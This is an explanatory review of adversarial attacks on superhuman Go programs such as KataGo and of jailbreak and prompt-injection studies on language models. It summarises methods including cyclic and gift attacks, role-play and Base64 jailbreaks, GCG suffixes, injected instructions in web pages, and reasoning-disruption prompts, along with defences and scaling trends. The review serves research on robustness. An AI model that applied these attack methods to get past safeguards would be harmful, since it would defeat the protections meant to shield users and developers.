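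One objection is that KataGo had really won, because human players would agree at the end that its opponent's scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting. These games used a version of the Tromp–Taylor computer rules, which score the board more or less as it stands, so those stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules, received them as input to its network, and had its options for human-style play switched off. It therefore made a real mistake. In a sample of 250 games, after KataGo's last move, its network predicted a win by an average of 134.5 points, when KataGo was one move from losing by about 86.

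Even so, the pass attack is weak evidence about superhuman play. It worked in only 15% of games once KataGo had eight visits per move, and it failed completely from 32 visits. Wang and colleagues also stopped it with a hard-coded rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. After that, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. (The rule created a weakness of its own. In some positions whoever moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass, and another adversary learned to set up such positions.)

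### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against Latest with the passing rule in place, and it found a much more serious flaw. The adversary builds a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it, which decides the game.

KataGo could usually prevent this with a simple move that a person who had played for a few months might find, such as capturing the small group inside the ring. But KataGo's network typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often corrected that estimate only one move before the capture.

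The table gives the results from the final version of the paper. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| Version of KataGo | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest with passing rule | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Latest with passing rule | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Latest | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Latest | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Latest | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

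The objection about scoring rules doesn't apply here, because KataGo really does lose the stones. More search helps, but slowly. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, and KataGo still lost most of its games. (With only 50 games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.)

An expert on the team also identified positions where KataGo had its last chance to win. In ten games against an earlier adversary, KataGo had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight of the ten. The fully trained adversary's traps were harder to foresee. In five positions from its games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits, which suggests that more search reduces the weakness but no practical amount removes it.

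Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14.0% of a conservative estimate of KataGo's training compute. It was already winning 65% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits after using 4.7% of KataGo's compute, and 94% after using 7.6%. Tseng and colleagues later used a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the 14.0% figure to 10%.

### Other programs and human players

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search modelled every opponent as KataGo. It still won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that Wang and colleagues expected to be playing at a superhuman level. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the adversary loses to novices.

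People did much better against Go programs once they understood the attack. The team's Go expert studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Others repeated the attack against several programs, including FineArt, a closed program made by Tencent.

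An attacker therefore doesn't need access to a program to exploit it. The server bot had no connection with the researchers, and the expert prepared by studying games against a different copy of KataGo. Years of use by strong players also turned out to be poor evidence that KataGo was safe from attack. People had played against it and analysed games with it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either flaw.

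### AlphaZero

Around the same time, Timbers and colleagues attacked a private replica of AlphaZero, the DeepMind system whose training method KataGo builds on. Wang and colleagues report that this attack used a similar method and won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it had 800 visits per move.

Their aim was to estimate exploitability, which is how much a program π loses to the best possible opponent compared with perfect play:

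$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi',\pi) - u^*$$

Here u is the opponent's average payoff and u\* is the payoff when both sides play perfectly. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, u\* is 0. With this scoring, a program that loses a share w of its games to an adversary has an exploitability of at least 2w − 1. That gives at least 0.30 for the AlphaZero replica with 800 visits and at least 0.95 for Latest with 4,096.

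The AlphaZero result is weaker evidence about superhuman play, because nobody had tested the replica against people. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength in several indirect ways, and the estimates ranged from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly above the best humans. The result is mainly useful as independent evidence that the problem isn't specific to KataGo's code.

### How to judge a defended program

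KataGo's developers had not designed it to resist attacks, so dedicated work might have solved the problem quickly. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and judged them by two main standards.

"Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?" calls a program "human-robust" if there is never a point in a game where an ordinary skilled player could take over and reliably save it from a loss. The paper also measures how much compute an attacker needs to train a winning adversary. An attacker should need no more than the program's own training compute to win about half the games, because that is enough to train a copy of it. An attack that wins as often with much less compute exploits a real weakness.

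The table shows how each defended program did against new attacks. The attacker's compute includes the cost of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker wins | Attacker's compute (share of program's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
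| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

### Training on hand-made positions

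David Wu, KataGo's creator, began the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. He later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

The defence worked well against the original adversary. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the network from May 2023 beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the defended networks. The retrained adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, using a slight variation on the same trick.

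By December 2023 KataGo had received more than twice as much of this training. Tseng and colleagues beat that network with another cyclic attack and with a new kind of attack. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* (2024) calls the new kind the "gift attack", because KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, and a group that had seemed dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden by the rule. The gift attack worked much less well when KataGo searched more.

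In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Three months later, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero at 512 visits, and the cyclic attack's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 adversary for another 293 GPU-days against the new network, and it won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits. This extra training was equal to 0.7% of the 41,511 GPU-days that had gone into KataGo by then. They stopped training while the adversary was still improving, because games against KataGo with more search had come to require a lot of compute.

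As of 2026, it is not established whether later training has fixed the weakness. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and they did not test the larger and stronger networks that KataGo began releasing that month. Finding out would require training a new adversary against a current network. Beating the known adversaries would not be enough, because every defended network up to May 2024 had beaten the adversaries known at the time and still lost to the next one.

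### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary, far more than in Wu's training, and the rest against itself.

After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, losing a low single-digit percentage of games when it had enough search, but the ninth-round adversary still beat it (see table). Every adversary in the series used a ring, with differences in details such as the ring's size, its location and the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person defending against the attack, but KataGo's training on one version carried over poorly to the next.

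A defence is tested more fairly against an attacker that wasn't involved in its development. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. It used about 5% of the defended program's compute and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The original attack had won 97% of games at 4,096 visits against the undefended program, so the nine rounds did protect KataGo against the new adversary when KataGo searched more.

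This protection took about 6,600 GPU-days, including those used for the adversaries, on top of the 21,681 already used for KataGo. It also made the program weaker at ordinary Go, even though strength and robustness may not inherently conflict in the game. The defended program lost 66% of its games to the version it had started from.

Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them, so defending against a known attack takes relatively little compute.

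### A different kind of network

The third defence tested the idea that the weakness comes from convolutional networks, which build up their picture of the board from small neighbouring patches. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs all seem to use them. Wu suggested that such a network may learn a local method for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. A commenter on the article by Gleave and colleagues had a similar idea, and thought that extra training was only moving the weakness around "like squeezing a balloon".

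Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It learned entirely from self-play, so it couldn't inherit the flaw by copying the games of older programs. It took 563 GPU-days to train and was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search. *Adversarial policies in Go* estimates that it was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, and the program won two of three games against professionals.

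The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. This attack needed more compute relative to its victim than the attack on KataGo did. Training the adversary took more than four times as much compute as training the transformer, and the extra training alone took 73% as much. But the experiment shows that convolution isn't necessary for the flaw. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it.

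That leaves self-play as a leading possible explanation. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may learn to judge groups in a way that works in nearly all of its own games but fails badly on rings. *Beyond the Board* also raises the possibility that something in Go strategy itself is responsible. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations by training an equally strong program without self-play.

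None of the three defences made a program human-robust. An amateur could have prevented the losing blunders almost every time.

### What carries over from Go

The reply that KataGo was trained only on Go has some merit. Large rings of stones are very rare in ordinary games, so the program may have had too little training on them. A novice can learn the defence from a short explanation, but nobody can explain anything to KataGo. A language model has been trained on text about a huge variety of tricks and can take advice in words, so it might recognise a new version of an old trick.

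But lack of experience can't be the whole explanation. KataGo trained on rings after December 2022, and the program from the nine rounds trained on many games against adversaries that built them. Both still lost to variations that people find no harder to handle. If systems need separate training for each variation, developers can't count on general ability to handle variations they haven't thought of.

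Greater strength did protect KataGo against crude attacks. Wang and colleagues wrote a script that plays random moves near the edge of the board. Without search, a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training lost every game to it, while the newer, stronger network, Latest, lost 45% of its games as black, the script's best result against it. But when adversaries were trained against each of the two networks, each adversary did better against the network it had trained against than against the other. Greater strength seems to have changed which attacks worked without making KataGo safe from all of them.

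Attacks also did not require more compute as KataGo improved. Between May 2023 and May 2024, KataGo's total training compute grew by 60%, but training a successful cyclic adversary still took roughly 3,400 to 4,500 GPU-days, and training the gift adversary took only 1,865. This evidence is only suggestive, because the attackers also improved and reused their earlier work.

The comparison with people is a little unfair to KataGo. The cyclic adversary needed about a million training games, and nobody can look for a blind spot by playing a million games against a human professional who never learns from them. Outside Go, a company can also change its model during an attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest such defences but did not test them. These defences help less when an attacker can develop an attack on an open program and then use it on a closed one, as people did against FineArt.

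Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this hard to achieve in a small, well-defined game, it will probably be even harder in open-ended settings. The number of possible attacks supports their argument, since a Go player has a few hundred moves to choose from, while someone writing to a chatbot can type anything. Their argument is less convincing when applied to training, because self-play may give Go programs unusually narrow experience. The Go results are strong evidence that superhuman average performance doesn't guarantee robustness, but we can't infer from them how often broadly trained systems will have flaws this bad.

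The results also suggest that dedicated research will not fix the problem easily, since three dedicated defences failed. Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much computation, because each gain against a defended network had required more computation from the attacker. Tseng and colleagues propose finding attacks with less computation, so that a program can train against many more of them, and making programs learn more from each attack. They also suggest replacing ordinary self-play, for instance by training against a varied population of opponents or by using DeepNash, a method that directly seeks an unexploitable strategy. DeepNash has worked on Stratego, a board game with a far larger tree of possible games than Go.

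## Size and robustness in language models since 2022

Language models are a fairer test than Go programs of whether general ability protects a system from attack, because they learn from far more varied material than Go programs, which mostly play against themselves. Developers also build similar language models at several sizes, which makes it easier to separate the effect of size from other factors.

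### Early tests with human attackers

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, hired 324 people in the United States to talk a chatbot into saying harmful things. They collected 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions:

- a plain model with one sample conversation to imitate
- a prompted model, which had 14 sample conversations showing good behaviour
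- a rejection-sampling model, which wrote 16 answers and kept the two that a scoring model rated least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to earn high ratings from the same kind of scoring model

The scoring model had learned from earlier attacks which of two answers people found more harmful. By its ratings, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference to the other three versions. This supports the modest claim that scale makes safety training more effective. But the RLHF models had trained to do well on these ratings, and each trained with a scoring model of its own size, so the scoring models grew too.

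The attackers also rated their own success, and those ratings showed no clear trend with model size, though they may have been too noisy to show one. When three reviewers rated a sample of the same conversations, their agreement with each other and the attacker was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The prompted models show how ordinary tests can mislead. In earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts, the 14 sample conversations had made models much less toxic, especially the largest, but the same conversations made almost no difference against people trying to cause harm.

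In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how much longer an attack takes after adversarial training. They trained a classifier with 304 million parameters to detect story sentences in which a character gets hurt. Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and the contractors then found more with a tool that suggested word changes. The researchers retrained the classifier after each step.

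Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes on average to find a mistake in the original classifier and 26 minutes to find one in the final version. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. Both versions missed two of 2,447 injuries in ordinary stories, so testing only on those stories would have shown no improvement. Doubling the time an attacker needs is real progress, but half an hour per mistake is still very little protection.

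Ziegler and colleagues tested only one size of classifier. They expected a larger one to do much better, since limited capability probably caused many of the mistakes. But they thought it would leave them in "qualitatively the same situation", because the best models of 2022 still failed to understand many things that people understand. This argument weakens as models improve, and is compatible with the view that enough capability would solve the problem.

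### Two ways safety training can fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives reasons for pessimism that hold even if models understand well. It proposes that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses in safety training.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) describes two weaknesses in safety training. The first is "competing objectives". A chatbot learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can phrase a request so that refusing conflicts with the other two aims. The second is "mismatched generalization". Safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than the model's original training, so the model may understand a harmful request in a form that it never learned to refuse.

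To argue that scale won't remove the conflict between objectives, Wei and colleagues pointed to how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4. In simplified form, that training maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\right)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

Here r is the score for giving answer y to request x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, and z is text from the original training data. KL measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of π₀. The constants β and γ set how strongly the developer holds the model to its earlier behaviour.

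A short calculation shows why this matters. Leave out the last term, and let Δ be the amount by which a refusal outscores a harmful answer. The model that maximises the rest then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{\pi(\text{refusal}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_0(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{\pi_0(\text{refusal}\mid x)}\;e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

If Δ/β is 10, training cuts the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of about 22,000. If the model was equally likely to answer or refuse a prompt before training, it will now answer about once in 22,000 tries. But if an attacker finds a phrasing that the model was 100,000 times more likely to answer than to refuse before training, it will still answer about 82% of the time.

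The number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula, so size can matter only indirectly, for instance by changing the odds in π₀. This supports the claim that scale alone won't remove the conflict. The conflict may not be permanent, though, because a developer can choose a larger Δ or a smaller β, which might make the model less useful.

Wei and colleagues tested their ideas on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' safety tests. The table gives the share of requests for which each attack succeeded against GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

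| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 3% | 3% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% |
| Request in Base64, a standard text encoding | 3% | 34% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 resisted role-play attacks better than GPT-3.5 Turbo but was more vulnerable to encoded requests, which the older model mostly couldn't read. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI also improved its safety training between the two models.

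Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, and some evidence suggests that Anthropic had trained it to. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one attack of another kind worked. Training KataGo against known attacks likewise didn't protect it from new ones.

Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode a message, for example, can't detect harmful content in it. Scale can therefore still be important for robustness, provided that developers also scale up their safeguards.

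They could study these commercial models only from outside, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this hypothesis prominent but says the causes of jailbreaks are not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the second weakness by combining attacks that a model resists individually.

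### The same design at many sizes

Testing the strongest claim about scale requires models that differ only in size and have had no training against attacks. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used ten Pythia models, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). After conversion into classifiers, these models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers also tested Alibaba's more capable Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

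They trained the models on up to six classification tasks, with 20,000 examples for each. One task was to detect spam, and another was to tell positive IMDB film reviews from negative ones. Two more were to choose the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations. The last two were artificial tasks, checking whether two passwords match and finding the longer of two words. A seventh test measured whether Qwen2.5's chat models refused harmful requests.

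All three attacks added a short string, usually nonsense, to the end of the text. One chose the string at random. GCG, the strongest, used the model's gradients to improve the string step by step, and BEAST built it piece by piece without gradients. For classification, Howe and colleagues defined the attack success rate as the share of correctly classified examples that the model got wrong after the attack, so the mistakes a small model made without an attack didn't count against its robustness.

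In models not trained against attacks, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size didn't help on the word-length task. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones seemed somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

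These results count against the claim that scale alone brings robustness. Differences in ordinary skill can't explain them, because the smallest and largest Pythia models were both at least 98% accurate at detecting spam before the attack.

Even the large improvement on film reviews applies only to a weak attack, because GCG had just ten steps. More steps raised the success rate smoothly at every size. Howe and colleagues described the relation as

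$$\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}=a\,\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

where p is the attack success rate and κ is the attacker's compute. A smaller a means that extra compute helps the attacker less. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time. If a is 1, a hundred times the compute raises its success rate to about 50%, but if a is 0.5, only to about 9%.

Larger models often had a smaller a, which is an advantage if the trend continues. But GCG's slope barely changed with model size in the two artificial tasks, and BEAST's slope on spam got worse for the defender as Pythia models grew.

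The refusal test showed the clearest trend in favour of size, as each larger Qwen2.5 model was harder to attack than the one below it. Unlike the classifiers, these chat models had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones had learned more from it. The result is better evidence for the modest claim than for the strongest one, but it comes from a single model family whose training is only partly public.

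### Training larger models against attacks

Howe and colleagues then repeatedly attacked each classifier and trained it on the results. In each round they added 200 new attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and the ordinary data. They also strengthened the attacks over the rounds, from 8 steps of GCG to 64.

This worked much more reliably than increasing model size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved, with no sign of the conflict between accuracy and robustness that appears in image classifiers.

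Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still used more compute, because the compute for each round is proportional to the model's size. A larger model's ability to learn more from each example is therefore very valuable when people have to write the attacks, as Ziegler and colleagues' contractors did. But if a program can generate unlimited attacks, a developer can reach the same robustness with less compute by using a smaller model.

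In spam detection, an attack using one millionth of a Pythia model's original training compute succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training with ten times the attack's compute, or one hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, reduced the attack's success rate to less than 10%.

Protection carried over to some attacks that the models had not trained on:

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
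|---|---|---|
| GCG at the end of the text | BEAST at the end | Models of all sizes kept much of their protection |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG 90% of the way through | Larger models kept most of theirs, while some small ones stopped improving |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the beginning | No size was reliably protected |
| Random string | GCG at the end | Small models gained more than large ones |

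The second row is good evidence that larger models learn a more general lesson from the same training. The third shows how limited that lesson still was. Moving the nonsense from the end of a message to the beginning wouldn't confuse a person, but it largely defeated the training. (The researchers ran this test only once for each model because it took so much compute, so its details are less certain.)

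### When attackers and defenders both spend more

Adversarial training makes a model harder to attack, but the attacker can respond by spending more too. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute GCG needed to succeed on 2% of examples after different amounts of adversarial training. If A is the attacker's compute and D is the compute spent on defence, a straight line on logarithmic scales means that

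$$A = k\,D^{s}$$

With a slope s of 1, the attacker has to double its compute whenever the defender does. The slope was below 1 for every model size studied, so the attacker could keep up by increasing its compute by a smaller factor than the defender. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender using ten times as much compute would force the attacker to use only about 3.2 times as much. To force the attacker to use ten times as much, the defender would need a hundred times as much.

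The slope only describes how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides use more compute, so a slope below 1 doesn't mean that attacks take less compute than defence. The developer trains the model once, while GCG in these experiments had to find a new string for every example. An attacker with thousands of requests would have to run the search thousands of times, unless one string works on many of them.

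Larger models could still reverse the attacker's advantage. In these experiments, attackers had to spend more to attack a larger model than a smaller one when spending on defence was equal. If a developer increases model size and adversarial training together, the spending needed for an attack could therefore rise faster than it does for a model of fixed size.

Part of this effect is simple arithmetic. Let N be the number of parameters and R the number of training rounds. Both an attack step and a training round take compute roughly in proportion to N. Now suppose that the number of steps an attacker needs grows as $R^{s}$, whatever the model's size. Then A is proportional to $N R^{s}$ and D to $N R$, which gives

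$$A \propto N^{1-s}D^{s}$$

When s is 0.5, making the model ten times larger and using ten times as much compute on defence means the attacker also needs ten times as much compute. Neither side gains an advantage, even though the larger model is no harder to fool at each step. For the defender to gain one, attacks on larger models must also need more steps after the same number of rounds.

Before adversarial training, attacks on larger Pythia models consistently needed more steps than attacks on smaller ones, and the larger models kept this advantage during training. Attacks on Qwen2.5 models needed similar numbers of steps at every size, so the case for an eventual reversal is weaker for Qwen2.5, the more modern family.

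It is also a long extrapolation. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models of up to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion against attacks, and all were classifiers. A bug undercounted the compute used to attack the largest Pythia model on the spam task, and the researchers had to correct an estimate by hand. This matters because the largest model is the most important one for judging a trend. The trend could also level off, as robustness in image classifiers seems to do below 100%.

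In practice, the attacker's costs may not rise with model size either. Someone using a commercial service pays the advertised price per request, regardless of how much compute the developer uses. An attacker might also develop an attack on a small open model and try it on a large one. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

GCG generates training examples slowly, and Howe and colleagues note that faster methods might change the slopes in the defender's favour. They also left out other ways to spend compute on defence, such as separate filters or longer reasoning before an answer.

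### Comparing open models

Most comparisons of open models measure the correlation between size and attack success across whatever models are available. These comparisons cover more attacks and developers than a study of one model family can, but the models differ in much more than size.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models from 15 families, each with at most 5 billion parameters. They used 70 harmful questions and 12 tests, one of which was simply to ask the question directly. The rank correlation between size and average attack success was +0.11, with a p-value of 0.51. (A rank correlation of +1 would mean that every larger model was easier to attack.)

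For AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive, two attacks that start from human-written templates, the correlations were statistically significant, at +0.44 and +0.50. Wang and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at following complicated prompts. Some of the smallest models resisted elaborate attacks but gave answers that had little to do with the question, so the attacks probably failed because these models couldn't follow the prompts, not because they were safe.

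Whether larger Qwen3 models are more robust depends heavily on the attack. The table includes a 14-billion-parameter model that the researchers tested for comparison. Each figure is the share of questions that got a harmful answer.

| Parameters | Direct question | AutoDAN | SimpleAdaptive | Average of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 35.7% | 48.6% | 41.4% | 45.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 24.3% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 50.4% |
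| 4 billion | 22.9% | 48.6% | 70.0% | 40.5% |
| 14 billion | 20.0% | 10.0% | 95.7% | 40.6% |

The largest of the four models was the safest against direct questions and AutoDAN but by far the most vulnerable to SimpleAdaptive. This difference almost disappears in the average across attacks, which is also of little use for judging security because an attacker who can choose would use SimpleAdaptive.

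Training choices could matter more than size. MiniCPM-2B comes in two versions, one of which was trained further on which answers people prefer. That version gave harmful answers in 60.5% of tests on average, compared with 41.7% for the other.

If the 59 models were independent, a correlation of +0.11 would be compatible with true values from about −0.15 to +0.36. The study therefore rules out a strong overall relation among small models, but not a weak one in either direction. The real uncertainty is larger because models from the same family aren't independent. The models also all have fewer than 5 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about much larger ones.

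*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses Across Seven Large Language Models* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on the same 250 prompts. Larger models gave harmful answers less often, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but the p-value was 0.12. Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size does not predict robustness, which is a much stronger claim than their data support.

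Seven models are too few to settle the question. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.94 to +0.22. If it were −0.64, a study of seven models would have about a 25% chance of finding a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 17 models.

The study has other problems that more models wouldn't fix. The seven models came from five developers, so differences in size are mixed up with differences in safety training. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 62.0% of prompts, while Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size, gave them to 29.2%. The prompts were fixed in advance, so the study didn't measure how the models would do against an attacker who adapts. Each model answered each prompt only once, with some randomness in its wording, so a second run could give somewhat different rates.

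The measure of attack success is perhaps the biggest problem. Phi-4, one of the seven models compared, judged the answers, and Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked its verdicts against human ratings. They counted an attack as successful even if Phi-4 rated the answer only partly harmful, and most of the successes were of this kind. If only fully harmful answers are counted, the published rates give a correlation of +0.32 between model size and attack success, which would mean that larger models are slightly easier to attack.

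## Reasoning time and attacker strength since 2025

A developer can also scale up the compute that a language model uses while answering. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they reply, and a developer can control roughly how long they think. This led to the newest claim about scale, that models resist attacks better when they think for longer, even if nobody has trained them to resist attacks. But greater capability also makes models better at attacking other models and a jailbroken model more useful to the attacker.

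### Letting a model think for longer

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested the claim on o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models. They asked the models for different amounts of reasoning, without adversarially training them for the tasks or telling them about the attacks.

Most of the tasks had one clear right answer. In some, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or seven times the correct result. In another, the model looked up a fact on a web page that also contained the attacker's instructions to output a certain word.

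Some attackers filled the part of the prompt they controlled with examples of the wrong behaviour. Others used a second language model, which had up to 25 attempts and used each failure to improve the next. The most powerful attackers had access to the model's internals and could adjust its numerical inputs directly, which ordinary customers can't do.

Longer thinking usually lowered the attack success rate when attacker effort was held fixed. In many of the clear-cut tasks the rate approached zero, though a measured rate of zero doesn't rule out rare failures. These results are better evidence that scale brings robustness than anything from model size, because longer thinking is a general way to improve answers and several of the attacks were adaptive.

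The gains were smaller against human attackers. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Level of thinking | Successful prompts from other levels that also worked here | Average attempts per success |
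|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level roughly doubled the number of attempts a tester needed. That implies the success rate per attempt fell from 9% to about 4%, so a tester with 50 independent tries would still have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. With only 20 successes per level, the small differences among the middle three levels could easily be due to chance.

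### Where longer thinking fails

Longer thinking made little difference when the rules were ambiguous. The automated attacker often took a harmful question, removed the harmful purpose, and asked for general information on the same subject. It succeeded within a few attempts however long the model thought. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading, which counted some answers as harmful even though the model's own rules may have allowed them. They compare the model to a judge, who may apply a clear law better with more time but can't fix a badly written one. Their explanation seems fair, but many real requests are ambiguous in the same way, so this exception covers a large part of the problem.

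As reasoning compute increased, the attacker's success rate sometimes rose before it fell. With very little compute, the model couldn't follow the more complicated malicious instructions, so the attack failed.

Attackers can also target the model's reasoning. The researchers found a prompt that made the models reason less, which worked well against o1-mini but much less well against o1-preview. Developers can watch for unusually short reasoning. A model can also get stuck in long, unproductive reasoning, which the researchers call "nerd sniping". At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. This doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the failures, since a confusing input could cause both.

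All these experiments measured robustness only by the final answer. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) confirmed that longer thinking can also make smaller open models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, more robust. But when the attacker could read the intermediate steps, longer thinking consistently made the models less robust.

Longer reasoning could give a model more chances to produce something the attacker wants. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of containing it. The chance that it appears somewhere is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000, even if the final answer is a refusal. Hiding the reasoning prevents attackers from reading it directly, but Wu and Xiang warn that attackers may still extract it, or exploit models that use tools while they reason.

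The benefit of longer thinking may also depend on dedicated training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra thinking helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Adversarial training makes attacked inputs more familiar, so it should increase the gain from extra thinking. The experiments supported this "rich get richer" pattern. Less robust models also gained from extra thinking when the researchers weakened the attack, which kept the inputs closer to the models' training data. If this is right, developers can't expect longer thinking to make up for skipping adversarial training when attacks are strong.

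### Thinking and non-thinking models

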